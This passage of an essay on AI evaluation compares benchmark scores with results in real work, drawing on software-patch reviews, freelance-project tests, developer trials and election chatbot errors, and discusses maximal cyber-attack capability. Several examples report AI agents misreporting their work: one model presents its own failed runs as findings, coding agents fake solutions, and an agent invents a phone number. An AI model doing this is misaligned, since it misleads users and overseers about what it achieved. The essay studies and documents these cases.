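Here a is the AI model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The method estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population. An AI model with a = 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty (d = 0) and a 27% chance when d = 2. The generalised accuracy is the average of these chances over all difficulties. In this example it is about 65% if the difficulties follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.

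The researchers applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalised accuracy were close to the simple averages and had narrower margins of error. The extra precision depends on assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty distribution, which testers can partly check against the data.

The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, compares two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On questions about simple tables, the models were more consistent when they answered the same question again, but their results varied more from one question to another. On questions about whether an argument was logically valid, it was the other way round.

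Generalised accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark. A mixed model fitted to graduate science questions can estimate how an AI model would do on more such questions, but not how it would do on invoices. The method therefore makes each success rate in the weighting example more trustworthy but doesn't help choose the weights.

### Uneven ability and construct validity

The choice of tasks would matter less if models were about equally good at everything. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, use the word "jaggedness" for the uneven pattern of strengths and weaknesses that they and others have found in AI models. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, propose measuring each ability against people:

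standardised score = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

This comes closer to a common unit. In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above average on both, by 2.29 in mathematics and 0.47 on the puzzles. GPT-6 Astra's 98.5% on the same puzzles would put it about 1.5 standard deviations above the human average, so it no longer has that weakness, though its 41.4% on AutomationBench suggests it has others.

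The common unit also has problems. The researchers treat the mathematics competitors as experts and the people who tried the puzzles as ordinary adults, so one standard deviation means something different on each test. The size of a standard deviation also depends on how much people vary, so on a task that nearly everyone does equally well, a small error by a model would produce a large negative score. A common unit also doesn't determine which tasks to include.

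Morris and colleagues discuss three ways of choosing tasks, which start from human cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, from practical skills, such as coding and writing, or from records of what people use AI for. Usage records are closest to a workload figure, but they point out that such records always lag behind events and that the value of tasks changes. Practical skills are easier for a buyer to interpret, but there is no agreed list of them. For example, the US government's occupational database has 232 work activities, while its European counterpart has about 14,000 skills.

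However the tasks are chosen, the test needs construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is meant to measure. A high score in a mathematics competition may show that a student has a general talent for mathematics, because we know a lot about how abilities correlate in people. But a model may have learned to solve competition problems without being equally good at spotting a mistake in a budget. Morris and colleagues warn that nobody can safely infer an AI's practical usefulness from cognitive tests until researchers have checked that the two correlate.

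A test can also lose its value after people start competing on it. Kramer and colleagues observed that computer designers adapt their machines to popular benchmarks, and that Linpack results had come to follow theoretical peak in most cases. Strohmaier found that within five to seven years, only three of the eight NAS Parallel Benchmarks, another widely used set, still distinguished well between systems. AI benchmarks lose their value much faster, as ARC-AGI-3 did when the best score went from below 1% to 99.9%. An official AI workload would need to be replaced regularly, and testers would need to run the old and new versions on the same models during each changeover. Otherwise, a change in the test could look like a change in the models.

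### Several mixes instead of one

A laboratory could best answer the objection about weights by publishing the success rate for each type of task and letting readers apply their own weights. Supercomputing has a precedent in SSI, a Los Alamos National Laboratory measure that compares two machines by a weighted geometric mean. Analysts can set the weights for their own workloads, which helps when several organisations are buying a machine together.

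A buyer who knows that 70% of its tasks are routine could then calculate A's 77% and B's 68% itself. Many buyers don't know their mix that well, and a casual reader won't do the arithmetic. For them, an independent body could define a few standard mixes, such as office administration, software maintenance and customer service, and publish results for every mix. If each laboratory chose its own mixes, or quoted only its best result, the selection problem would return.

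Flexible weights also require enough tasks of every type. With 100 tasks of each type, B's 60% on the second mix would have a margin of error of about 6 points. A buyer interested only in difficult tasks could use only 100 of the 300 results, and the margin of error on B's 50% would be about 10 points.

This arrangement leaves some judgement to the people who define the task types. "Routine" could cover both sorting email and filling in tax forms, and a model might be good at only one. Kramer and colleagues, who had experience of both approaches to buying computers, thought rigid weighting and scoring would be "a step backwards" from informed judgement based on measurements. Separate scores suit that kind of judgement better than one total. A regulator that needs a pass mark would still have to choose one set of weights or require a minimum score on each task type.

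Premise 3 therefore holds for a described workload, but not for ordinary use in general. An outsider can test the claim that a system "completes 77% of tasks in this mix, counted by task", but not the claim that it "completes 77% of ordinary work".

### Could one discount replace the measurements?

A fixed discount, such as multiplying every maximal result by 0.7, would avoid all this work.

The first difficulty with a fixed discount is that the correct multiplier depends on the customer's mix of tasks as well as the model, much as a computer's utilisation depends on the program it runs. Suppose A and B from the weighting example both have a maximal result of 95% on a prominent benchmark. A's correct multiplier would be 0.81 for the first mix and 0.48 for the second, and B's would be 0.72 and 0.63.

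A universal multiplier also can't help anyone choose between models, because multiplying every score by 0.7 leaves them in the same order. It would score a model that never made a mistake at 70%. It would make claims sound more modest without adding any information about a particular model.

A separate discount for each model would avoid those two faults, but somebody would have to estimate it without measuring ordinary performance. That would be possible only if a model's maximum result predicted its typical result well. Psychologists have studied the same question in people.

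### Typical and maximum performance in people

In 1988, Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli compared two measures of supermarket cashiers' performance. For typical performance, they used the average number of items scanned and the number of cancelled entries per shift. For maximum performance, they recorded speed and accuracy over short timed periods. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, a review of research on hiring, report that the two kinds of measure "correlate only slightly". Ranking cashiers by a timed test would therefore have shown a supermarket little about who was fastest on an ordinary day.

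Beus and Whitman (2012), in *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, combined the results of later studies and estimated the correlation between the two at 0.42. Maximum performance therefore accounts for only about 18% of the variation in typical performance (0.42 squared). If both measures follow bell curves, the person with the better maximum in a randomly chosen pair would also have the better typical performance about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation also varied with task complexity, type of measure and study setting.

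Motivation explains much of the difference between typical and maximum performance. *Working Hard and Working Smart* explains that people perform at their maximum when they know someone is assessing them, accept an instruction to do their best and have to concentrate only briefly. Klehe and Anderson had 138 students look up product prices on two shopping websites for an hour and a half. Under maximum conditions, the students' motivation rose and became less closely related to their results, while knowledge and skill became more closely related. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) reports a similar pattern in the teamwork of 167 business students. Ability predicted both kinds of performance, but motivation predicted only typical performance.

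The figure of 0.42 is not an estimate for AI. The gap between a model's maximal result and its ordinary results comes largely from test conditions that a tester can record, not from motivation. The correlation across AI models may be much higher in a group that includes both old and new ones, because a much stronger model will usually do better under any conditions. It could be much lower among the few leading models that a buyer is likely to compare.

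Even a perfect correlation would not guarantee a fixed multiplier. If ordinary scores were always 20 points below maximal ones, the multiplier would be 0.78 for a model with a maximum of 90% and 0.50 for one with a maximum of 40%. Readers could then subtract 20 points instead. With a weak correlation, no formula based on the maximum alone would predict ordinary performance well.

Klehe and Latham quote a 2007 review in which Sackett said that little research had directly addressed the size of the link between people's typical and maximum performance. He thought a fair comparison needed the same kind of measurement at the same time, with reliable results for both. Many studies had compared different tasks or different periods, so some of the apparent gap may have come from those differences. An AI laboratory can avoid this problem by giving a model the same tasks under both sets of conditions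 on the same day. If it compared a maximal result in mathematics with an ordinary result in accounting, some of the gap could come from the difference in subject.

A range of past discounts could still help a buyer who has no better estimate. If earlier models from the same company had completed between half and four-fifths as many of the buyer's tasks as expected from their headline scores, the buyer could plan for a similar shortfall. But somebody would first have to measure those models on the buyer's work, and a new model or scaffold could fall outside the range.

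## How benchmark scores compare with results in real work

Most studies of real work find that AI models do worse than their benchmark scores suggest. The direction of this gap fits Premise 2, which likens a maximal AI result to a computer's theoretical peak and ordinary performance to its measured throughput. The size of the gap is much less settled. It depends on the standard for accepting work, how long people need to check it and how the product is configured, and some of the best-known measurements are already out of date.

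### Code that passes the tests but not the review

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real software faults, gives a model the code as it stood before the fix and a description of the problem. Epoch AI explains that the grader then runs two sets of automatic tests on the model's patch. One set failed before the original fix and should now pass, and the other passed before and should still pass. In a real open-source project, maintainers also read each proposed change before they merge it.

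In March, METR (2026) measured how much difference that check makes. Four active maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's faults. The patches came from five models dating from mid-2024 to September 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%.

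After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic test score. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the faults, and that the maintainers would have merged its patch for about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

METR's margin of error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate for human patches, which is based on only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would make the gap about 16 to 30 points, large even at the low end.

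Most of this gap comes from the maintainers' stricter standard for accepting patches. Some of the rejected patches did not fix the fault or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which a contributor would normally learn from reviewers' comments. The models had only one attempt and received no comments. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of these problems, so it doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The review was lenient in one respect, because METR told the maintainers not to reject a patch for lacking new tests.

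Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write them to check one particular change, so the tests can reject a different solution that works. METR found little sign of this in its sample. When maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they found a valid patch for only one of the 27 faults involved.

### Time spent checking

METR's trials with software developers measured how long tasks took instead of whether they succeeded. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence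 interval 2% to 39%). At the time, the best models could solve 40–52% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

A model can solve half of its tasks and still waste its user's time. Suppose a developer first gives each task to the AI and does it by hand if the result is unusable. Then

expected time with AI = r + (1 − s) × h

Suppose a developer would need time h to do a task alone. With the AI, the developer spends time r instructing it, waiting for it and checking the result, which has a chance s of being usable. The AI saves time only if s is greater than r ÷ h.

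If h is 60 minutes and r is 20, the AI has to succeed more than a third of the time to save time. At a 50% success rate, the average task takes 50 minutes, 17% less than without the AI. At 25%, it takes 65 minutes, 8% more. The minutes are invented, and the developers in the trial mostly worked alongside the AI instead of handing over whole tasks. But the two success rates are close to those in the merge study, where the average model passed the tests on 58% of the faults and satisfied the maintainers on 23%. A developer who relied on the 58% figure would expect the AI to save time, but it might make the work take longer.

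METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. AI saves the most time on such tasks. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the selection bias worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task took.

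A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found time savings from 5% to 25% depending on the context. Its overall estimate was 20%, using values chosen to favour AI. Even that is modest compared with benchmark scores from the period, but benchmarks measure the share of tasks solved rather than time saved, so the figures need not match.

### Freelance projects judged by a client's standard

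Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on whole jobs, using 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork that include 3D models, floor plans, videos, audio and web applications. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. For each project, three reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

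The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects when the index came out in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 has the highest score so far, 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

Some reports give a slightly higher figure for Fable 5, such as the 16.1% that the newsletter Import AI (2026) published in early July. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese trade report, explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. The 16.1% corresponds to 35 passes out of those 218. The later 15.8% corresponds to 38 out of 240, so the testers presumably finished the remaining projects.

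The scores were low even though the agents worked under generous conditions. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics processor when it needed one, a high reasoning setting and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the critic was satisfied or the project reached its spending limit of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The 15.8% is therefore close to a maximal result, though on a realistic set of tasks.

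Poor quality is the main obstacle. Reviewers found poor work in 45.6% of the failed projects from agents tested at launch and incomplete work in 35.7%, and some projects had both problems. Project length seems to matter less than it does in software. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall on projects that took professionals longer, so it chose not to calculate time horizons. The models failed to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

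The merge study applied two standards to the same patches, so it is better evidence of a gap between peak and ordinary performance than a comparison of Fable 5's scores on different benchmarks. Subtracting 15.8% from the model's score on another benchmark would not measure that gap, because the tasks differ as well as the standard.

The freelance projects are also easier than much real work because they supply most of the context a worker needs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index, APEX-Agents and GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. They expect progress on all three to go with real usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. The index excludes jobs that require talking to the client, while an employee often has to find out what the client wants before starting. If missing context is a serious obstacle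 for AI, even a high automation rate would overstate how much of a profession a model could take over.

### Grading by people and by programs

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to do it. The agent opened both versions of a project in the proper software and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted the agent's threshold until its pass rate on four earlier models matched the human graders' rate of about 3%, then tried it on two newer models.

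| Model | Human reviewers | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

This directly tested a fixed correction, which failed on the next generation of models. One cause is that newer models produce work that looks right at a glance. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it submitted was crude and misshapen. A judge that cannot operate the 3D software well will miss these flaws. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it could help track progress.

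GDPval has a similar problem. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI reported that its automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, and warned that the grader could not fully replace experts. An agreement rate doesn't show which way the errors go. Suppose experts would pass 50 of 100 reports. A grader that wrongly passes 15 and wrongly fails 15 agrees with the experts on 70 reports and also passes 50 in total. A grader that wrongly passes 30 and wrongly fails none also agrees on 70, but it passes 80.

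A GDPval score given by experts and one given by a program are therefore different measurements, and a reader needs to know which one a company is quoting. METR suspects that the lessons of its merge study also apply to GDPval-AA, a variant of the test. OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, so there is no score to compare (EconoTimes, 2026).

### Two-thirds of the criteria, none of the jobs

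Epoch AI tested six models on 11 of its own staff's tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. On average, their output met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

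The missing criteria were often the important ones. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone would have had to notice the mistake and repeat the experiment, and finding such a mistake may take much of the time needed to do the work properly.

The same output can accurately be given a score of 65% and a pass rate of zero. The score counts criteria met, while the pass rate counts finished jobs, so a laboratory that publishes a workload figure would have to say which it means. The zero also needs some caution, because if a test's makers drop each task once AI can do it, the pass rate will stay near zero however good the models become. Epoch removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at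 the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Epoch has since repeated the exercise with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of best benchmark scores, met the employee standard.

### Success in everyday use

AI companies could use their own records to compare benchmark scores with results in real work. These records cover customers' actual requests, which no benchmark does, but they seldom show whether the work was right. For example, a user who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up, and a programmer who accepts a change may find a fault in it a week later.

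Success rates from usage records also depend on which tasks people have learned to give the model. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of routine requests and 20% of difficult ones. If users send equal numbers of each, its success rate is 55%. If they learn to do more of the difficult tasks themselves, so that nine in ten requests are routine, the rate rises to 83% even though the model hasn't changed. METR's second trial had the opposite bias, because developers withheld the tasks that suited AI best.

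*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) took more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's occupational database and collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. It found that AI had improved gradually across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. But it included only text-based tasks that a language model could reasonably attempt, so its results describe a part of each job that favours AI. Showing how much of people's actual demand falls in that part would still require usage records.

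### Seven chatbots and a disputed configuration

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products on ordinary voters' questions. The test produced 151,872 answers covering 63 closely fought races (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). In the October data, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*). In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

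Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to voting questions one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. General benchmark scores would not have predicted the difference between Claude and ChatGPT, since the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI had tied on Artificial Analysis's index in September. However, the voting test covered whole products, which may have been running models other than the ones that tied.

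Anthropic objected to how the test was set up. McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that part of the test used Anthropic's developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the web.

The objection is reasonable, because most voters use the website or the app. If the web results were comparable, though, the missing safeguards made little difference. Separate error rates for the two interfaces would be better evidence than either side's assurance. Even if Anthropic is entirely right, the overall figure would change only moderately. If each product supplied an equal share of the answers, leaving Claude out would lower the figure from 13.9% to about 10.7%.

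Benchmark results raise the same issue, since OpenAI tested Astra outside ChatGPT. Companies and their critics both find the developer interface convenient because they can send it thousands of questions automatically. A software company that builds Claude into its own product would also use that interface, so it is that company's ordinary configuration.

### How quickly the figures age

The voting figures may have been out of date within weeks, since Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) had reported on a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. The fall to 13.9% in October is not good evidence of improvement, because an answer can be incomplete without being wrong.

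The Remote Labor Index kept the same projects and standard, so changes in its scores are easier to interpret. The best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months. Anyone still relying on the first figure would have underestimated Fable 5 by a factor of six. The share of projects that AI could not do fell proportionally less, from 97.5% to 84.2%.

Changes to the test setup, as well as better models, raised the score. At launch, the spending limit was $30 per project and the agents ran in more basic scaffolds. By July, the limit was $50 or $150, each model ran in the strongest commercial scaffold for its family, and the setup included the critic. The Center for AI Safety says the critic improved results, but it gives no score for an old model in the new setup, so the published figures don't show how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the setup. Buyers can use the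 commercial scaffolds too, which makes the later score more relevant to them even if it exaggerates the models' progress.

A sudden rise in the automation rate is also compatible with the gradual improvement that Mertens and colleagues found. The index counts a project only when the work is good enough for a client, so quality can improve for months with almost no effect on the count, and then many projects can reach that standard at about the same time. Scale Labs' direct comparisons between models showed steady improvement while the automation rate was still close to zero.

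METR's two trials suggest a similarly fast change. Tasks took 19% longer with AI in early 2025, while returning developers took 18% less time with it later that year. The confidence intervals overlap and the second trial had serious selection problems, so the size of the change is uncertain. METR thinks developers were getting more help from AI by early 2026. The 19% slowdown is still a sound result, but it applies to tools that few programmers now use.

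Careful studies are especially likely to report on older models because they take so long. The newest model in METR's merge study was about six months old when the results came out and is now more than a year old. Automatic benchmarks can test a model on the day of its release, which is one reason they dominate announcements.

### Whether the gap belongs to the model

METR also converted the results of its merge study into 50% time horizons, first using the automatic tests and then using the maintainers' decisions. The faults and the scaffold were the same for all five models.

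| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's horizon was twice as long when its code was scored by automatic tests as when maintainers judged it, and GPT-5's was roughly 20 times as long. These estimates are noisy because most of the faults take people similar amounts of time to fix, and METR is confident only in the general finding that the tests give horizons that are much too long. Part of the variation seems to come from differences between the models. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models, which would explain why GPT-5 came second on the tests but tied for last in the maintainers' judgments.

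The average gap between the test score and the maintainers' acceptance rate also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Different maintainers reviewed each project, so this could reflect stricter reviewers, harder conventions or both. Across all five models, the acceptance rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test score, but METR calls this weak evidence. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score.

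Premise 2 therefore correctly warns that benchmark scores can overstate performance in real work, but it can't be used to convert one figure into the other. Benchmark success was higher than acceptance by maintainers in all three projects, and the models that led Epoch's index could not meet its employee standard. But the gap can change with the model, scaffold, task or reviewer.

The same is partly true of computers, since LineShine's utilisation depends on the program. Still, LineShine's owners can run the same program in six months and expect nearly the same speed. A fixed version of an AI model, tested in the same scaffold by the same reviewers, might give equally steady results. But customers often buy a service whose model, instructions and safeguards the company can change without renaming it, so a measurement of last month's Copilot may not describe this month's.

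## When the maximum is the figure that matters

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. A business would probably reject accounting software that failed seven times in ten, but a company defending its network has to worry about the three successes, because an attacker who fails can try again.

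For some questions the maximum is the right answer, and a figure for ordinary performance would mislead the people asking them. The case for correcting headline scores downward is weakest for these questions.

### One success may be enough

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten will succeed 97% of the time. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 7%. At that rate, an attacker with ten tries would still have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Recognising the right answer is usually the difficulty with repeated attempts, but attackers can see whether they got in.

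The average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it works. If an attempt costs $200 and works one time in a hundred, each success costs $20,000. An office assistant with a 1% success rate would be useless, but a criminal gang might pay $20,000 to break into a large company's systems.

These calculations overstate the attacker's chances. A failed attempt on a real network can alert the defenders, whereas AISI noted in July that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. A model may also get stuck at the same obstacle every time, in which case more attempts wouldn't help. These are good reasons to publish the success rate per attempt as well as the fact that the model succeeded, but not to publish only the average of 22 steps, which doesn't show that the model ever finished.

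Some safety rules depend only on whether a model can do something. OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The definition doesn't include a success rate. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out this level, and it stepped up testing of its safeguards. It makes sense for evaluators to worry more about scores that are too low than too high, because an underestimate could lead a company to release a dangerous model without adequate protection, while an overestimate leads to delay and expense.

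### Expensive now, cheap later

Forecasters also want the maximum because a result that only a well-funded laboratory can afford today may be widely affordable next year, as happened with the o3 preview's scores.

Costs have fallen even faster in cybersecurity. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that on AISI's newest simulated network, GPT-6 Astra's median cost per success was $429 and its median time was 42.6 hours. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, the medians were $168 and 15.4 hours, which are 61% and 64% lower.

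Capabilities also spread to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and whose safeguards a skilled user can remove. AISI found this summer that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. If the shorter lag held, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. That is only an extrapolation, and AISI cautioned that its finding could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps. Still, a defender who waited until the ability showed up in ordinary use would lose most of the time available to prepare.

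### Why one test cannot easily measure both

In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that average performance and upper bounds need different kinds of test. Several of the 17 researchers also worked on the Princeton reliability study, so they want both reliability reported beside accuracy and better measurements of the maximum.

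Measuring an average takes dozens or hundreds of tasks, all run under the same conditions, which limits how much a tester can spend on each one. Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini spent about $20,000 having Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. A benchmark of 100 such tasks would cost about $2 million per model, before any repeats.

To find an upper bound, a tester can run a single task with a large budget and help the agent past obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability in question. For example, a website may present a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. An agent that stops there scores zero on a benchmark, even if it could have done the rest of the task. A person can solve the puzzle and let the agent carry on, but nobody can do that for hundreds of tasks every time a new model comes out.

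Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the 17, and his collaborators asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed when working alone and faked their solutions, but one of them, Claude Code, succeeded with a person guiding it. The result for unaided work was accurate, but it was not the limit of what people could do with these agents.

Kapoor and colleagues think benchmarks can err in both directions. Scores are too low when the budget is small, the model refuses a request, or the software around it breaks. They are too high because a task precise enough for automatic marking is also precise enough to train on, and because test environments leave out many of the complications of real work. Adjusting scores downward to correct for overestimation makes any underestimation worse.

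They propose the open-world evaluation, in which an agent tries one or a few long tasks in a real setting, people may step in, and researchers study the record of what the agent did. The category's boundaries are loose, and they include Carlini's compiler even though it ran in a closed environment.

The compiler also shows that an AI system may succeed at a hard task and still fail at an easier one. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, but users complained that it failed out of the box on "hello world", the simple program that beginners usually write first. Peak computer speed is different, because a computer that reaches a certain speed can also run more slowly.

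### An agent publishes an app

For their own first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Benchmarks already test whether agents can write code. The researchers were more interested in the rest of the job, such as filling in Apple's forms, putting a privacy policy online and passing Apple's review.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a freely available scaffold. The researchers gave it a Mac to control, along with email, code-hosting and Apple developer accounts. They spent about eight hours and $50 on the setup, and did two practice runs to find faults. They told the agent that this was a test, and that they would count unnecessary requests for help but not necessary ones. They feared that it might otherwise avoid asking when it should.

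In 45 minutes the agent built an app for breathing exercises and submitted it. Apple approved it ten days later. The agent made two errors:

- It could not find the login details for the Apple account that the researchers had given it, and a person had to step in.
- It invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for the real one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the researchers found out only afterwards.

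The researchers count this as one manual intervention, but people stepped in five times. The other four were due to Apple's rules, such as requiring a person to approve a login, or to faults in the setup. The published app also had a sound switch that did nothing.

The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took only $25 of that, and most of the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. The $1,000 figure is right for the trial as run, but a spammer who checked once a day would pay much closer to $25 and could spread the setup work over thousands of apps. Kapoor and colleagues had the spammer in mind when they warned Apple four weeks before publishing.

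The trial is very weak evidence of how often agents succeed, because one success in one run is statistically compatible with a true success rate of 5%. Even at that rate, a published app would cost about $500 to build and submit, which is less than most developers would charge, so the warning to Apple still holds. A company deciding whether to rely on an agent for its own apps would need many more runs.

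The researchers acknowledge other limits. Nobody can repeat the trial exactly because Apple's procedures and the internet keep changing, and it had too few runs to rank models. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the trial did not test whether the agent could have answered any. The trial also covered only one app, which was deliberately simple.

### How testers avoid scores that are too low

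A model that completes a task without cheating can do that task, but a failure may mean only that the tester wrote a poor prompt or set the token limit too low. Zorz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's newest network used 73.1 million tokens. A limit of 50 million would have stopped at least half of the runs, and they would have counted as failures.

In its July 2026 guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has testers decide on their purpose before they choose a method, and it treats finding the upper bound and estimating typical use as separate aims. Testers comparing models should always mark the answers by the same rules, but they need not give every model the same prompt. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, a prompt that suits one model and confuses another would understate what the second can do. The guide suggests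 average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

Trying many prompts can also push a score too high, for the same reason that picking the best of several runs does. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly, whichever of 20 prompts it gets, the best prompt will score about 63% by luck. The guide calls tuning and reporting on the same questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. To prevent it, testers should split a benchmark into three separate parts:

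| Part | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory set | 2–5 questions | Trying things out by hand |
| Tuning set | 70–80% of the questions | Choosing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation set | 20–30% of the questions | The reported score |

Splitting the benchmark makes the reported score less precise. A benchmark of 200 questions would leave about 50 for that score, and a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The guide describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, since the number of questions in each part is what matters.

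The network also wants testers to read the records of failed runs, because the model may have refused the request, misunderstood it or given the right answer in the wrong format. Testers should check that the provider is not serving a weakened version of the model, record whether safeguards were on or off, and list the settings they tried and rejected. The list lets readers judge how hard the testers tried, which matters most when they report that a model could not do something.

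The guide covers only automated tests and refers readers elsewhere for open-world evaluations and the problems specific to testing agents. That gap matters because much of the most worrying evidence now comes from agents.

### What the EU code asks of elicitation

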